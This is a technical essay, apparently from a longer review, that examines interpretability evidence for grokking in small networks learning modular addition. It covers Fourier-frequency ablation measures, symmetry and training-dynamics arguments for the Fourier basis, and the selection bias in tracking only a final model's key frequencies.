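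Mehendale and Chopra take the rise in excluded loss as a sign that the network is removing its memorising components, so they place the rise in the cleanup phase. Nanda and colleagues place it in circuit formation and say that excluded loss levels off during cleanup. The modulo-5 example supports Mehendale and Chopra on what the measure responds to, because excluded loss rises there only when the memorised bonus shrinks. If the same is true of the main run, the network was already losing memorised components well before epoch 9,400, and the phases are less cleanly separated than their names suggest.

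*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) reports a similar analysis for addition modulo 197, using accuracy instead of loss. The restricted and excluded curves also show dominant frequencies emerging as the network groks.

The most useful negative case is a run that Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay. It never grokked and its excluded loss did not rise, so they suggest that the Fourier circuit never formed. This fits their account, but it is only one run, and they don't explain how they chose key frequencies for a network that apparently had none. The choice matters because removing the wrong frequencies would also leave excluded loss flat. The variant that tries all 56 frequencies would avoid this problem.

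Networks also grokked later with less weight decay and sooner with more. The epoch counts in the paper's text, about 3,000 for a weight decay of 0.3 and 20,000 for 3.0, show the opposite, but they appear to have been swapped.

Mehendale and Chopra tracked how strongly the embedding concentrates on a few frequencies, a measure related to the Gini coefficient. It rose before the jump in nearly every network that grokked, but it also rose in all seven that memorised and never generalised. A slow rise in Fourier concentration is therefore weak evidence that a network is about to grok.

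### How gradual was the change?

Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is the gradual strengthening of a structured mechanism, followed by the removal of memorised components, rather than a sudden shift. Two further plots from the main run support the claim of gradual strengthening. They show that the five cosines in the logits grow stronger during training, and that accuracy using only the key frequencies improves before the network's test accuracy does.

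Gradual growth can produce a sudden jump in accuracy. In the modulo-5 example, with the bonus fixed at 10, the network gets the unseen pair wrong until A reaches about 14.5. At that point the gradually growing wave starts to outweigh the bonus, and the network gets the pair right from then on.

But the internal change in the main run was not uniformly gradual. Restricted loss also bends when grokking begins, even though it leaves out most of the memorised signal. If the waves in the example grow at a constant rate, each increase of 2 in A cuts restricted loss to roughly a quarter, so the curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale. A downward bend there would mean that the waves themselves had started to grow faster.

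Nanda and colleagues have a tentative explanation for such an acceleration. Each part of a circuit is of little use until the others exist, so the gradients that build it are weak at first. As each part improves, the others become more useful, and all the gradients get stronger.

Restricted loss also keeps falling after epoch 9,400, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the circuit as complete by the start of cleanup. The evidence fits a long period of slow circuit growth followed by a shorter one in which both the circuit and the visible behaviour change quickly.

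Nanda and colleagues drew the phase boundaries after seeing the whole run and gave no numerical rule for placing them, so the boundaries are not independent evidence for three separate processes. A stricter test would fix such a rule on some runs and apply it unchanged to others. Mehendale and Chopra did this for a different quantity, the effective rank of a weight matrix, which is roughly the number of independent directions it uses. They defined their timing measure on 15 seeds and then found the same pattern on 15 new ones.

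A long plateau in test loss also does not always hide a slow build-up of the final solution that these measures can detect. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) adapted restricted and excluded loss to a task in which a network must classify whether two numbers have the same parity. In the four runs they examined, the plateau lasted at least 5,000 epochs, but restricted loss stayed near chance for almost all of it and began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss. Lin and Wang had selected runs with a long plateau and a sharp transition, and only 105 of 1,000 met their criteria, so 50 epochs may not be typical even of this task.

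### Predicting the moment of transition

Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict the transition, because they have no general way to recognise the critical point in advance. The time of memorisation doesn't predict it either, because networks that finish memorising at the same time can grok thousands of epochs apart.

In the 29 networks of Mehendale and Chopra, the gap between the halfway point of restricted loss and the 95% mark had a standard deviation of about 650 steps, which is small compared with the range of grokking times. But you can't use the halfway point to forecast grokking, because you already know when the network grokked by the time you can locate it. Computing the curve requires the finished network's key frequencies, and finding its halfway point requires knowing where the curve ends.

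Later work has looked for signals available during training. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) reports a quantity that, 100 to 200 epochs ahead, separates runs that grok from runs that don't. However, its main pattern appears only when the runs are aligned at the moment they grokked, which a researcher watching a live run does not know. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) sets an explicit threshold and reports the trade-off between false alarms and advance warning. Any forecasting claim needs to report this trade-off, because a signal that appears before every jump is of little use if it also appears when no jump follows.

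### Early presence and later cause

The restricted and excluded losses are both ablations, so they provide causal evidence about a checkpoint's current answers. If removing the waves at epoch 5,000 greatly increases the training loss, the network depends on those waves then. Neither measure alters training, so they can show that the components were present and usable early, but not that their growth caused the later jump.

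The finished network depends on the key frequencies, so in one sense the jump could not have happened without them. But it is unclear whether their earlier growth triggered the cleanup. The curves would look much the same if weight decay had strengthened these frequencies and eroded the memorised solution as two largely separate effects, with the erosion determining when the jump happened.

Answering this question requires changing the components and letting training continue. You could take the checkpoint at epoch 5,000, remove the key-frequency components from its weights and see whether the network groks later than an untouched copy. Since any damage might delay grokking, you would also need a control copy with an equally large part of its weights removed at other frequencies. You could also strengthen the key components, or copy them in from a later checkpoint, and see whether the network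 groks sooner. Switching off weight decay at epoch 9,400 would test whether the cleanup depends on it. Nanda and colleagues report no experiments of this kind on the main run.

Such results would still need careful interpretation. A network that loses its five key frequencies might grok with five others, which would show that the original five were unnecessary, but not that the network could grok without a Fourier circuit. Removing weights could also damage memorisation, because the memorising solution and the Fourier circuit share the same matrices.

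Knowing the features only at the end of training is less of an obstacle for experiments that interfere with training than for forecasting, because the network can be trained a second time. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes a design that first trains a network normally to find the directions in which its weights move, then trains it again from the same starting weights while interfering with the updates. In earlier work with this approach, suppressing updates outside those directions prevented grokking, while increasing the curvature that the training path explored had no effect. Researchers could use the same design to suppress the five key frequencies from the start of a second run.

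Lin and Wang saved the full training state at many points on the plateau, changed the weight decay for 500 epochs, then restored it and let training continue. One of their tasks was addition modulo 67, with 16 networks. Changes early in the plateau shifted the time of generalisation in no consistent order. Later in the plateau, with test accuracy still at chance, more weight decay reliably made the network generalise sooner, and less made it generalise later. This is good evidence that weight decay influences the timing before test accuracy rises. But weight decay acts on every weight, so the experiment cannot separate the growth of the waves from the removal of memorised components.

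Mehendale and Chopra found evidence against the idea that a pressure towards low rank causes grokking, even though effective rank falls sharply around the same time. They limited the rank of individual matrices from the start of training. Limiting one of the transformer's hidden-layer matrices to rank 32 left the average grokking time almost unchanged, at 14,350 steps against 14,100 in the control, and tighter limits made grokking later or less reliable. Limiting the embedding's rank prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs.

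Limiting the rank required writing a matrix as a product of two smaller ones, which changes training even when the rank is unrestricted. In a simpler network without attention, this factorization alone made grokking seven to eight times faster. Without a full-rank control factored in the same way, low rank would have appeared to speed up grokking.

Side effects also complicate interventions on a network's representations. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) describes an intervention that sometimes sped up grokking and sometimes stalled it, because it also increased the weight norm. With that increase removed, none of 40 runs stalled, compared with 6 of 20 before, and the typical speed-up was larger when the weight norm was held lower. An experiment that strengthens the key frequencies would face the same problem, so it would have to hold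 the weight norm fixed before attributing earlier grokking to those frequencies.

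## What justifies using the Fourier basis before the network has learned it

At epoch 1,000 of the main run, the network answered its training pairs without detectable help from the key frequencies. Restricted and excluded loss still use sines and cosines to measure it. Four arguments might justify this: the basis can express any network, it follows from the symmetry of the task, training changes each frequency almost separately, and removing the sines and cosines from a network changes its answers. The arguments differ in how early in training they apply and how well they carry over to the transformer that Nanda and colleagues measured.

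### Completeness

The Fourier basis can reproduce any list of 113 weights exactly, whether trained or random. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* relies on this to write each neuron's random starting weights as a constant plus one cosine per frequency, each with its own size and phase. If you scale the basis functions to length 1, the squared coefficients add up to the sum of the squared weights, so any part of that sum outside the key frequencies must be in the other coefficients.

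But countless other bases have the same properties, so although completeness makes the reading possible, it gives no reason to prefer sines and cosines. If you rotated the Fourier basis at random, you could still recover every list exactly. Neither basis would stand out in an untrained network. Five frequencies make up ten of the 112 non-constant directions, so they would hold about 9% of the variation, as would any other ten directions chosen in advance.

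### A basis that follows from the task

Symmetry does give such a reason. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the Fourier basis from the addition table alone.

Fix the first number a. As b runs through the 113 numbers, the right answer runs through the same numbers, a steps ahead. Each value of a therefore corresponds to a shift, and the whole task consists of 113 shifts. Write Sₓ for the operation that shifts a list f by x places:

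(Sₓ f)(y) = f(y + x), with y + x taken modulo P.

The order of two shifts doesn't matter, because SₓS_y and S_ySₓ both shift the list by x + y. Shifts also preserve a list's length as a vector, since they only reorder its entries. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, operations with these two properties share a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors, which here are lists that every shift multiplies by a number.

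To find them, take the shift by one place and require S₁f = ωf. Then

f(y + 1) = ω f(y), and so f(y) = ωʸ f(0).

After P steps you are back at the start of the list, so ω to the power P must be 1. That leaves exactly P solutions:

ω = exp(2πik/P) and f(y) = f(0) exp(2πiky/P), with k = 0, 1, …, P − 1.

These are the Fourier waves in complex form. The P values of ω are all different, so each belongs to a single wave, and no other basis works for all the shifts.

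For real weights, you combine frequencies k and P − k into a cosine and a sine. By the addition identities, a shift mixes these two with each other but never with another frequency. This symmetry is a good reason for the measures to treat each cosine–sine pair as a unit and keep or remove both together.

The derivation uses only P and the rule for addition, so a researcher could do it before training starts.

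If the basis were instead learned from the network, for example by taking the singular vectors of the finished neuron-logit map, part of the apparent progress would be guaranteed. The singular vectors of any matrix capture as much of it as possible with as few components as possible, so the finished map would look highly concentrated in them compared with other bases, even if the network had only memorised its data. Measuring earlier checkpoints along these directions would be much like measuring their distance to the final weights. The Fourier basis does not guarantee progress in this way, because the finished map could have been spread over all 56 frequencies.

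Learned features can also miss structure that a task-based basis reveals. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that learns a dictionary of features from a network's activations, on small transformers that had grokked modular arithmetic. Xu then checked which features responded to the main directions of recent weight change. Different directions shared no more features than random directions did, although for addition the same directions showed clear peaks in the Fourier basis. Xu points out that researchers can choose the right Fourier basis for modular arithmetic only because they already know the symmetry group. Nobody knows the corresponding basis for language.

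The symmetry argument has limits even for modular addition. The symmetry holds for the complete table but not for a training set with 30% of the pairs. If you add 1 to the first number in every training pair, only about 30% of the resulting pairs will be in the training set. The random starting weights don't have the symmetry either, and the derivation doesn't rule out a network storing its training answers in some unrelated way.

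You also have to know which symbol stands for which number. If someone shuffled the 113 labels, the network would learn the task just as well, but a researcher using the shuffled order would see weights spread over many frequencies.

### Separate equations for each frequency

A basis can suit the task without suiting the way a network learns it. Wang and colleagues therefore also derive how the weights change during training. They study a two-layer network in which each hidden neuron has three lists of P weights: u for the first input, v for the second and w for the candidate answers. On the pair (a, b), the neuron adds σ(uₐ + v_b)·w_c to the logit of candidate c, where σ is the activation function. For small inputs,

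σ(h) ≈ c₁h + (c₂/2)h².

With small weights, the training data affect the gradient mainly through a few conditional probabilities, which Wang and colleagues call probability signatures. One of them is the probability of each answer when you know only a. In the complete addition table this is 1/P for every answer, because one number on its own tells you nothing about the sum. As a result, the contribution of the linear term c₁h cancels at leading order. The quadratic term survives because it contains the product of uₐ and v_b. For the weight that belongs to input x, this gives

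duₓ/dt ≈ C [ (1/P) Σ v_y w_{x+y} − v̄ w̄ ] − λuₓ, with the sum over all y.

Here v̄ and w̄ are averages, λ is the strength of weight decay and C is a constant, positive for the activation function they mainly use. The sum multiplies v by a shifted copy of w, so the Fourier basis simplifies it. Write Uₖ, Vₖ and Wₖ for the complex Fourier coefficients of the three lists, and conj for the complex conjugate. For every frequency except zero,

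dUₖ/dt ≈ C′ Wₖ conj(Vₖ) − λUₖ
dVₖ/dt ≈ C′ Wₖ conj(Uₖ) − λVₖ
dWₖ/dt ≈ C′ Uₖ Vₖ − λWₖ

where C′ is another positive constant. Only one frequency appears in each set of three equations. How a neuron's coefficients at frequency 14 change depends on those coefficients alone, and not on the ones at frequency 15. In the original coordinates, the change in a single weight uₓ depends on all 113 entries of v and all 113 entries of w.

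A simple case shows what the equations imply. If the three coefficients have the same size r and matching phases, then

dr/dt = C′r² − λr.

The frequency grows if r starts above λ/C′ and shrinks if it starts below. Growth speeds up as r increases, so frequencies within a neuron compete. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* also finds this competition.

This derivation is the best available reason to expect Fourier structure during training as well as at the end, but it assumes small initial weights, an activation function with a quadratic term near zero, a complete and correctly labelled table, and plain gradient descent with very small steps. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the approximation holds throughout training. As the weights grow, further terms appear that make neurons and frequencies affect one another.

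They do estimate the error from incomplete data. Suppose the training set contains a fraction ρ of the table, a fraction α of its labels are random, and no weight is larger than ε. The sampling error then averages zero over possible training sets, and at a fixed learning rate its variance is at most a constant times

[ (1 − ρ + α) / (ρP³) ] · (c₁²ε² + c₂²ε⁴).

In their main experiments, ρ is 0.8 and α is 0.1, so (1 − ρ + α)/ρ is 0.375. For the transformer, which was trained on 30% of the pairs with no wrong labels, this ratio is 2.33, about six times as large.

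Starting with tiny weights doesn't solve this problem. If the weights have scale ε, the main term is a product of two weights, so its square shrinks like ε⁴, while part of the error variance shrinks only like ε². That part comes from the linear term, which no longer cancels when pairs are missing, and it mixes different frequencies. If the weights are small enough, it can outweigh the main term. The theory is therefore less well justified for a network trained on 30% of the table, especially while the network is memorising.

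### How well the equations match real networks

Wang and colleagues tested the approximation on a network with P = 113, 2,000 hidden neurons and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The predicted gradient had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the actual one, where 1 means they point in the same direction. This is close, but leaves about a fifth of the gradient's squared length unexplained. Most neurons shrank towards zero during training, and the few that grew each became concentrated on a single frequency.

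They also trained a small network on the complete table modulo 7 and ran the simplified equations from the same starting weights. About half of the 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and for 93% of those the simplified equations led to the same frequency as real training. The agreement is impressive, but it involves only about 25 neurons, and P = 7 allows only three distinct frequencies, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

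The effect of the activation function matched what the theory suggests. Networks with a linear activation hardly learned the training data. Those with tanh, whose Taylor expansion at zero has no quadratic term, generalised poorly, while those with x² or ReLU generalised well with suitable weight decay.

The ReLU result matters because the transformer uses ReLU, but the derivation doesn't strictly cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* offers a way to connect the derivation to ReLU. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and when a network's neurons have evenly spread phases, the x terms cancel. This leaves the |x| terms, which, like x², treat positive and negative inputs alike. Replacing ReLU in a trained network with |x| or x² left its accuracy at 100%, whereas x or x³ reduced it to about 4%, roughly the chance level for P = 23. Because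 this test examines how a finished network computes its answers, it supports the training equations only indirectly.

For transformers, there is less direct evidence about training. Xu trained two-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 and extracted the main directions of the weight updates over 20 consecutive steps. To interpret a direction, Xu moved the addition network's weights slightly along it, measured how much the internal activations changed for each input pair, and averaged the results over pairs with the same sum. For the three leading directions, a single frequency accounted for 33%, 16% and 40% of the variation.

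Xu compares these figures with 2.1%, the share each of the 48 frequencies would have if all were equal. That baseline is too low, because even in pure noise the largest of 48 shares would average about 9%. Two of the three directions are still far above this level. These spectra come from checkpoints saved after grokking, so they show that late updates favour Fourier waves, but not whether early ones do. For multiplication, Xu found comparable peaks only after reordering the numbers to suit that operation.

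### Did earlier theory presuppose the basis?

Wang and colleagues criticise *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* for starting its analysis with a Fourier decomposition of the weights. In their view, this presupposes that the Fourier basis is relevant to modular addition. The earlier work did choose the transform because of what trained networks look like.

However, this criticism concerns how the basis was found, and the proof can be valid even if the criticism goes unanswered. Because the basis is complete, writing the weights in it assumes nothing about them. The analysis then has to show that the frequencies evolve separately, which would not be true of the components in an arbitrary basis.

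*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) had also derived that Fourier features emerge step by step in a two-layer network that squares its inputs, but it described a precise explanation of them as an open problem. In its modulo-20 example, the input encoding was made of three cosine waves of different strengths, so some frequencies were already stronger than others in the inputs. This isn't the case when each number is an abstract symbol.

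Wang and colleagues add a way to calculate a suitable basis from the training data, and they tried it on a second operation, bitwise XOR, which takes two binary numbers and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. For the numbers 0 to 63, fixing one input again gives a set of reorderings that can be applied in any order with the same result. Their shared eigenvectors are the Hadamard vectors, whose 64 entries are all +1/8 or −1/8. Each reordering either leaves such a vector unchanged or flips its sign.

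The theory therefore predicts that the weights will concentrate on Hadamard vectors instead of sines and cosines. Such neurons did appear and grow during training, with the same Hadamard vector dominating all three of a neuron's lists. This is better evidence for the method than rederiving the already familiar Fourier basis. But XOR is a fairly easy test because it has the same kind of regularity as modular addition.

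### Why training might end with waves

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, explain the network's final state without analysing how training reaches it. A network's margin is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score, on the input pair where that difference is smallest. Scaling up all the weights would increase the margin without changing any answers, so they fix the total size of the weights and ask which network has the largest margin.

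They consider two-layer networks that square their neurons' inputs, have at least 4(P − 1) hidden neurons and learn from the complete table. They prove that in every such network with the largest margin, each neuron uses a single frequency in both its input and output weights. Other networks can answer every pair correctly without being concentrated on a few frequencies, but their margins are smaller.

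As the penalty on large weights approaches zero, the margin of the best solution to the penalised loss approaches the largest possible. Gradient descent may not find that solution, but the squaring networks that Morwani and colleagues trained came close to the predicted margin. Their proof measures weight size by adding up the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, whereas ordinary weight decay adds up the squares. They still found similar waves in a ReLU network trained with ordinary weight decay on addition modulo 71.

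This supports the Fourier basis as a description of where training may end, but it gives no information about epoch 1,000. It also doesn't match the finished transformer in detail. The largest-margin network uses all 56 frequencies for P = 113, while the transformer uses only five, even though it has 512 neurons and the theorem would require only 448 to use all 56.

### Testing whether the network uses the waves

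Symmetry, training equations and margins give general reasons to expect waves, but they can't show what a particular checkpoint is doing. To find out, researchers often train a decoder to predict some quantity from the network's activations. If the decoder succeeds, the activations contain information about that quantity, but the network may never use it, and the decoder may have done much of the computation itself.

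Restricted and excluded loss directly test whether a checkpoint uses the key frequencies, because Nanda and colleagues keep or remove waves already present in its logits, without a trained decoder. Taking those frequencies from the finished network can't by itself lower the restricted loss. If the checkpoint's waves at those frequencies were random, they would boost wrong answers as often as right ones, and the average loss would be at or above the chance level of 4.73. A fall well below that level is therefore informative. A restricted loss that stays high is harder to interpret, because the network might be using other frequencies or no waves at all.

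The measures test the basis, the chosen frequencies and the dependence on a + b together. To test the basis separately, you could repeat the calculation with ten other functions of a + b, chosen by randomly rotating the Fourier basis. In a network that uses five frequencies, ten such functions would capture only about 9% of the useful signal on average. If these functions lowered the restricted loss of an early checkpoint as much as the Fourier waves did, the choice of basis would explain little of the reduction.

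### How far each argument reaches

| Argument | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Cleanup and after | Application to the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | applies, but favours no basis | same | same | direct |
| Symmetry | gives the task's basis, not the network's method | same | same | direct |
| Training equations | cover the first growth from small weights | uncertain | not covered | by analogy |
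| Largest margin | not covered | not covered | describes a possible end point | by analogy |
| Keeping or removing waves | detects no use | detects growing use | shows strong dependence | measured directly |

The two arguments that apply only by analogy concern networks that differ from this transformer in several ways. The transformer has attention heads, uses one embedding for both inputs and learns from 30% of the table. Its optimiser, AdamW, also rescales the update to each weight separately, which mixes frequencies that plain gradient descent would keep apart. This mixing need not prevent waves from forming, because the larger experiments of Wang and colleagues still produced neurons with single frequencies, and they appear to have used Adam, which rescales updates in the same way.

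The Fourier basis is hardest to justify during the memorisation phase. In the two-layer network studied in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, all the frequencies in each neuron grow at different speeds during memorisation and produce a "perturbed Fourier solution". If the transformer memorises in a similar way, its early Fourier coefficients describe something real about its learning.

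But the smaller network had a much easier task. It trained on 75% of the pairs, and because it adds the weights of its two inputs, it must give (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer. Ignoring order, it saw more than 90% of all pairs during training. The transformer saw only about half, and it has to learn that order doesn't matter.

For the earliest checkpoints, the case for the Fourier basis rests mainly on the task's symmetry. Because this reason doesn't depend on how the run ended, it justifies using the basis throughout training, even on random starting weights, but it doesn't show that an early network uses waves. Until the restricted or excluded loss responds, the coefficients are just an exact description of the network in coordinates that suit the task. A response in either loss is evidence that the waves matter to the network's answers.

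None of this favours frequency 14 over frequency 15, because the training equations have the same form for every frequency and the largest-margin network uses all of them.

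## Choosing the frequencies, and what is lost by keeping only those in the final model

The Fourier basis comes from the task, but the five key frequencies, one of 3,819,816 possible sets, come from a single finished network. The four other runs of Nanda and colleagues, with the same settings and different random seeds, ended with different lists:

| Run | Key frequencies | Shared with the main run |
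|---|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | none |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 | none |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 42 |

If you measured the finished seed 2 network with the main run's frequencies, the restricted loss would be close to the chance level of 4.73 and the excluded loss would be as low as the training loss, because the network's logits have almost no component at those frequencies. You would wrongly conclude that the network had learned no general solution, even though its loss on unseen pairs is 0.00000021.

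Seed 3 could mislead you in a less obvious way, because it shares frequency 52 with the main run. A single cosine of strength 20 gives a restricted loss of about 2.3, roughly half the chance level, so a complete circuit would look half built.

Across all ten pairs of runs in the table, the lists share three frequencies (31, 42 and 52). This is about what chance would produce, since lists of the same sizes drawn at random would share 2.8 on average. It fits the symmetry argument that no frequency is better than another for the task. The final list does not show how a particular run arrived at it.

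### How a few frequencies come to dominate

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied this in a network that adds modulo 59, where there are 29 frequencies. Each number has a trainable embedding of 128 values, and two hidden layers of 100 neurons process the pair. They trained on 80% of the pairs with a weight decay of 0.5. They measured a frequency's strength by the squared length of its Fourier coefficients in the embedding. All 29 frequencies had similar strengths at the start of training, but by the end all except three to five had shrunk almost to zero.

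Ding and colleagues tested whether the frequencies' initial strengths mattered. They took ten random starting embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, with new random weights in the other layers and a new choice of training pairs every time. How often a frequency remained at the end of training had a correlation of 0.85 with its initial strength.

The correlation is high partly because it compares averages over 50 runs. The outcome of a single run is much less certain. Networks with the same starting embedding ended with different frequencies, and some frequencies that were strong at the start disappeared. The initial embedding makes some frequencies more likely to remain, but the other weights and the training pairs also affect the result.

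They also changed the embedding before training. When they made one frequency much stronger than the others, it almost always remained, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. This is better evidence that initial strength affects whether a frequency remains than the correlation is.

How quickly a frequency changed in the first few steps also mattered. A linear classifier that used initial strength and early change sorted the frequencies into survivors and non-survivors with 83.8% accuracy. But only three to five of the 29 frequencies survive, so a rule that labels every frequency a non-survivor would be right 83% to 90% of the time. Unless the two groups were balanced before the test, the classifier's accuracy is little guide to how well anyone could pick the final frequencies in advance.

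Weak frequencies can also come back during training. In one experiment, Ding and colleagues built starting embeddings with two strong frequencies and set the other 27 close to zero. The strongest always remained, but training sometimes revived one of the 27 instead of keeping the second strongest. In another experiment, they kept only the frequency that had ended up strongest in an earlier run from the same embedding. The new network finished with four frequencies, three of which had started at zero. Ding and colleagues don't explain these revivals. The random weights in the hidden layers presumably respond to every frequency and could produce gradients that rebuild the missing ones.

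A related experiment suggests that the frequencies chosen with hindsight from the final model were better suited to the starting embedding than randomly chosen ones. When the researchers kept the two frequencies that had ended up strongest in the earlier run, the new network solved the task using only those two, with a loss of about 10⁻⁷. When they kept two random frequencies instead, the network had trouble solving the task and finished with at least three.

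### Competition within neurons

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains how a small advantage can grow. In its two-layer network, each neuron starts with some amount of every frequency in its incoming and outgoing weights. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the size of the incoming wave, β the size of the outgoing wave and D the phase misalignment, which is twice the incoming phase minus the outgoing phase. While the weights are small, and for neurons that square their inputs,

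dα/dt ≈ 2P αβ cos D
dβ/dt ≈ P α² cos D
dD/dt ≈ −P (4β − α²/β) sin D

A frequency grows fastest when D is close to zero. If D is more than a quarter-turn from zero, the cosine is negative and the frequency shrinks at first. For waves that start at similar sizes, D moves towards zero under the last equation, so the phases align and growth speeds up. If all frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate.

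As in the equations of Wang and colleagues, the frequencies don't affect one another at this stage, so they compete only in how fast each one grows. Small head starts matter because growth is faster than exponential. If one of two well-aligned frequencies starts 10% larger than the other, it is twice the size of the smaller by the time it has grown tenfold, and 11 times the size by the time it has grown a hundredfold. The equations won't stay accurate over that whole range, but they show how a small difference at the start can decide which frequency a neuron ends up with.

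The same work then divides a grokking run modulo 23 into three stages, which differ somewhat from the three phases of Nanda and colleagues. In the first stage, the network memorises the training data. By the end of this stage, around step 2,200, each neuron shown already has one dominant frequency and smaller amounts of others. In the second stage, the dominant frequency keeps growing while weight decay removes the others, and test loss falls sharply. In the third stage, from around step 10,000, weight decay causes almost all the remaining change, and test accuracy rises slowly to 100%.

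On this account, the network relies partly on the frequencies that later disappear to answer its training pairs before it generalises. A measure that keeps only the final frequencies removes the others when they matter most. This is useful for testing whether the general solution would work without their interference, but it describes the early network incompletely.

Competition within neurons can't fully explain why the finished transformer uses only five frequencies. Something must also lead different neurons to the same frequencies. If each of the 512 neurons settled on a frequency independently, with all 56 equally likely, each frequency would get about nine neurons, and the chance that any given frequency got none would be about 1 in 10,000. You would then expect the finished network to use all 56.

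The embedding is a plausible candidate, because all neurons take their input from the same 128 numbers per symbol and weight decay penalizes every frequency stored there. Ding and colleagues' results also suggest this, since more frequencies remained at the end when they increased the embedding width from 16 to 128.

### Looking back from the winners

Because the key frequencies are chosen by their final strength, their history can show a trend that comes partly from the selection. For example, if the strengths of 56 frequencies changed at random, in independent steps equally likely to go up or down, a plot of the average strength of the five that ended strongest would still tend to rise from the beginning.

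The average rises in a straight line. In a random process of this kind, for example, the expected value halfway through, given the final value, is half the final value. With 56 frequencies, the top five finish about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and halfway through they are already about 1.3 above it, measured against the spread at that time. On the plot, the network would appear to have been building these five from the first step, although no frequency had any tendency to grow.

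Keeping only the final model's frequencies affects plots of raw strength most. Nanda and colleagues plot the coefficients of the five key cosines, which grow smoothly over training, but they don't plot the other 51. If frequency 20 had grown just as smoothly until epoch 4,000 and then faded, the plot would look the same.

Restricted loss is better protected, because random waves would not lower it on average. But it can still miss a general solution that used other frequencies, as the modulo-5 example from earlier shows. There are only two frequencies, and each can answer every question alone. Leave out memorisation and suppose the network starts with frequency 2 and ends with frequency 1:

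| Checkpoint | Strength of frequency 1 | Strength of frequency 2 | Restricted loss, frequency 1 only | Restricted loss, both frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 5 | 1.61 | 0.061 |
| Middle | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.32 | 0.0077 |
| Final | 5 | 0 | 0.061 | 0.061 |

The early network already had a general solution at one frequency. The finished network has an equally good solution at frequency 1, its only key frequency. A measure based on frequency 1 leaves out the earlier solution. It starts at chance and falls steadily, which looks like a circuit forming.

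There is no evidence that the model in the main run relied on other frequencies early on and later switched to the key ones, and there is some evidence against it. If another frequency had been important early on, the largest excluded loss over all 56 frequencies should have risen before the excluded loss for the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues report broadly similar curves but don't show them, so other frequencies may still have made a smaller or shorter contribution.

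The frequencies that fade may also influence the ones that remain. Ding and colleagues fitted equations in which the change in each frequency's strength is a weighted sum of the strengths of all 29, plus a constant. The equations closely matched the first 1,000 training steps. Some weights between frequencies were positive and others negative. If these weights describe real influences, tracking only the final few frequencies leaves out part of what shaped them. But the equations have 870 coefficients in total, and the curves they fit are smooth and mostly falling, so a good fit is weak evidence of influence. Ding and colleagues warn that their ordinary regression may overfit, although a version with most coefficients set to zero gave comparable curves.

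### Where a short list or a sparsity score misleads

A short list of frequencies is enough only if the final network uses few of them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes a network with 512 neurons, trained on the complete table modulo 23, that uses all 11 available frequencies. This was not a grokking run, since no pairs were held out. But a wide network of this kind could also use every frequency when trained on only part of the table, and then restricted and excluded loss would not work.

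For example, an ideal lookup table might give the right answer a score of 10 on the 75% of pairs used for training and score everything else zero. Keeping all 11 frequencies in a + b averages the logits over all pairs with the same sum. The right answer then scores 7.5 above the others on every pair, seen or unseen, and the restricted loss is 0.012. Removing the same frequencies leaves the right answer with a score of 2.5 on the training pairs, which raises the loss there from 0.001 to 1.03. Both measures would therefore indicate a general solution, even though the network had only memorised the training pairs.

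Picking a fixed number of frequencies doesn't solve this problem, because the same number can discard much more of the embedding in one network than in another. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) took the five strongest frequencies in the embeddings of three networks that had grokked modular addition. They held 98.5% of the total squared strength in a transformer, but only about 75% in two networks without attention. The transformer's five include frequency 0, which is the constant term, so only four of them are waves.

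Sparsity scores don't require a list of frequencies, but they can be low in networks that generalise well. Nanda and colleagues' three networks with 20% dropout answered about 99.6% of the unseen pairs correctly, yet the Gini coefficients of their embeddings were only 0.19 to 0.20. The networks trained with weight decay in the same comparison had coefficients of 0.55 to 0.80. A researcher who used a threshold of 0.5 to detect the general solution would have missed it in all three dropout networks.

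These networks used eight or nine key frequencies instead of two to five, but that explains very little of the difference in Gini coefficient. Nine equally strong frequencies and 47 empty ones would give a coefficient of 0.84, so a value near 0.2 means that much of the embedding's strength lies outside the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the networks needed more training and that dropout encourages redundancy. The lack of weight decay may be enough to explain the low value, since nothing in these runs steadily removed the random starting weights at unused frequencies. In that case, a high Gini coefficient partly shows that weight decay has removed those weights, which can happen without a general solution and need not happen when there is one.

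The same is true of concentration on a few neurons. *Grokking Can Be Steered* trained networks modulo 31 with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. When the networks had just fitted the training data, the outgoing weights were spread almost evenly over the neurons. By the end of training, about 84 neurons were nearly unused. An adjustment that gave every neuron's gradient the same size kept almost all 256 in use, and the networks still reached 97.6% test accuracy with the same kind of Fourier solution. Following only the neurons that matter in a finished network would create the same selection problem as following only its frequencies.

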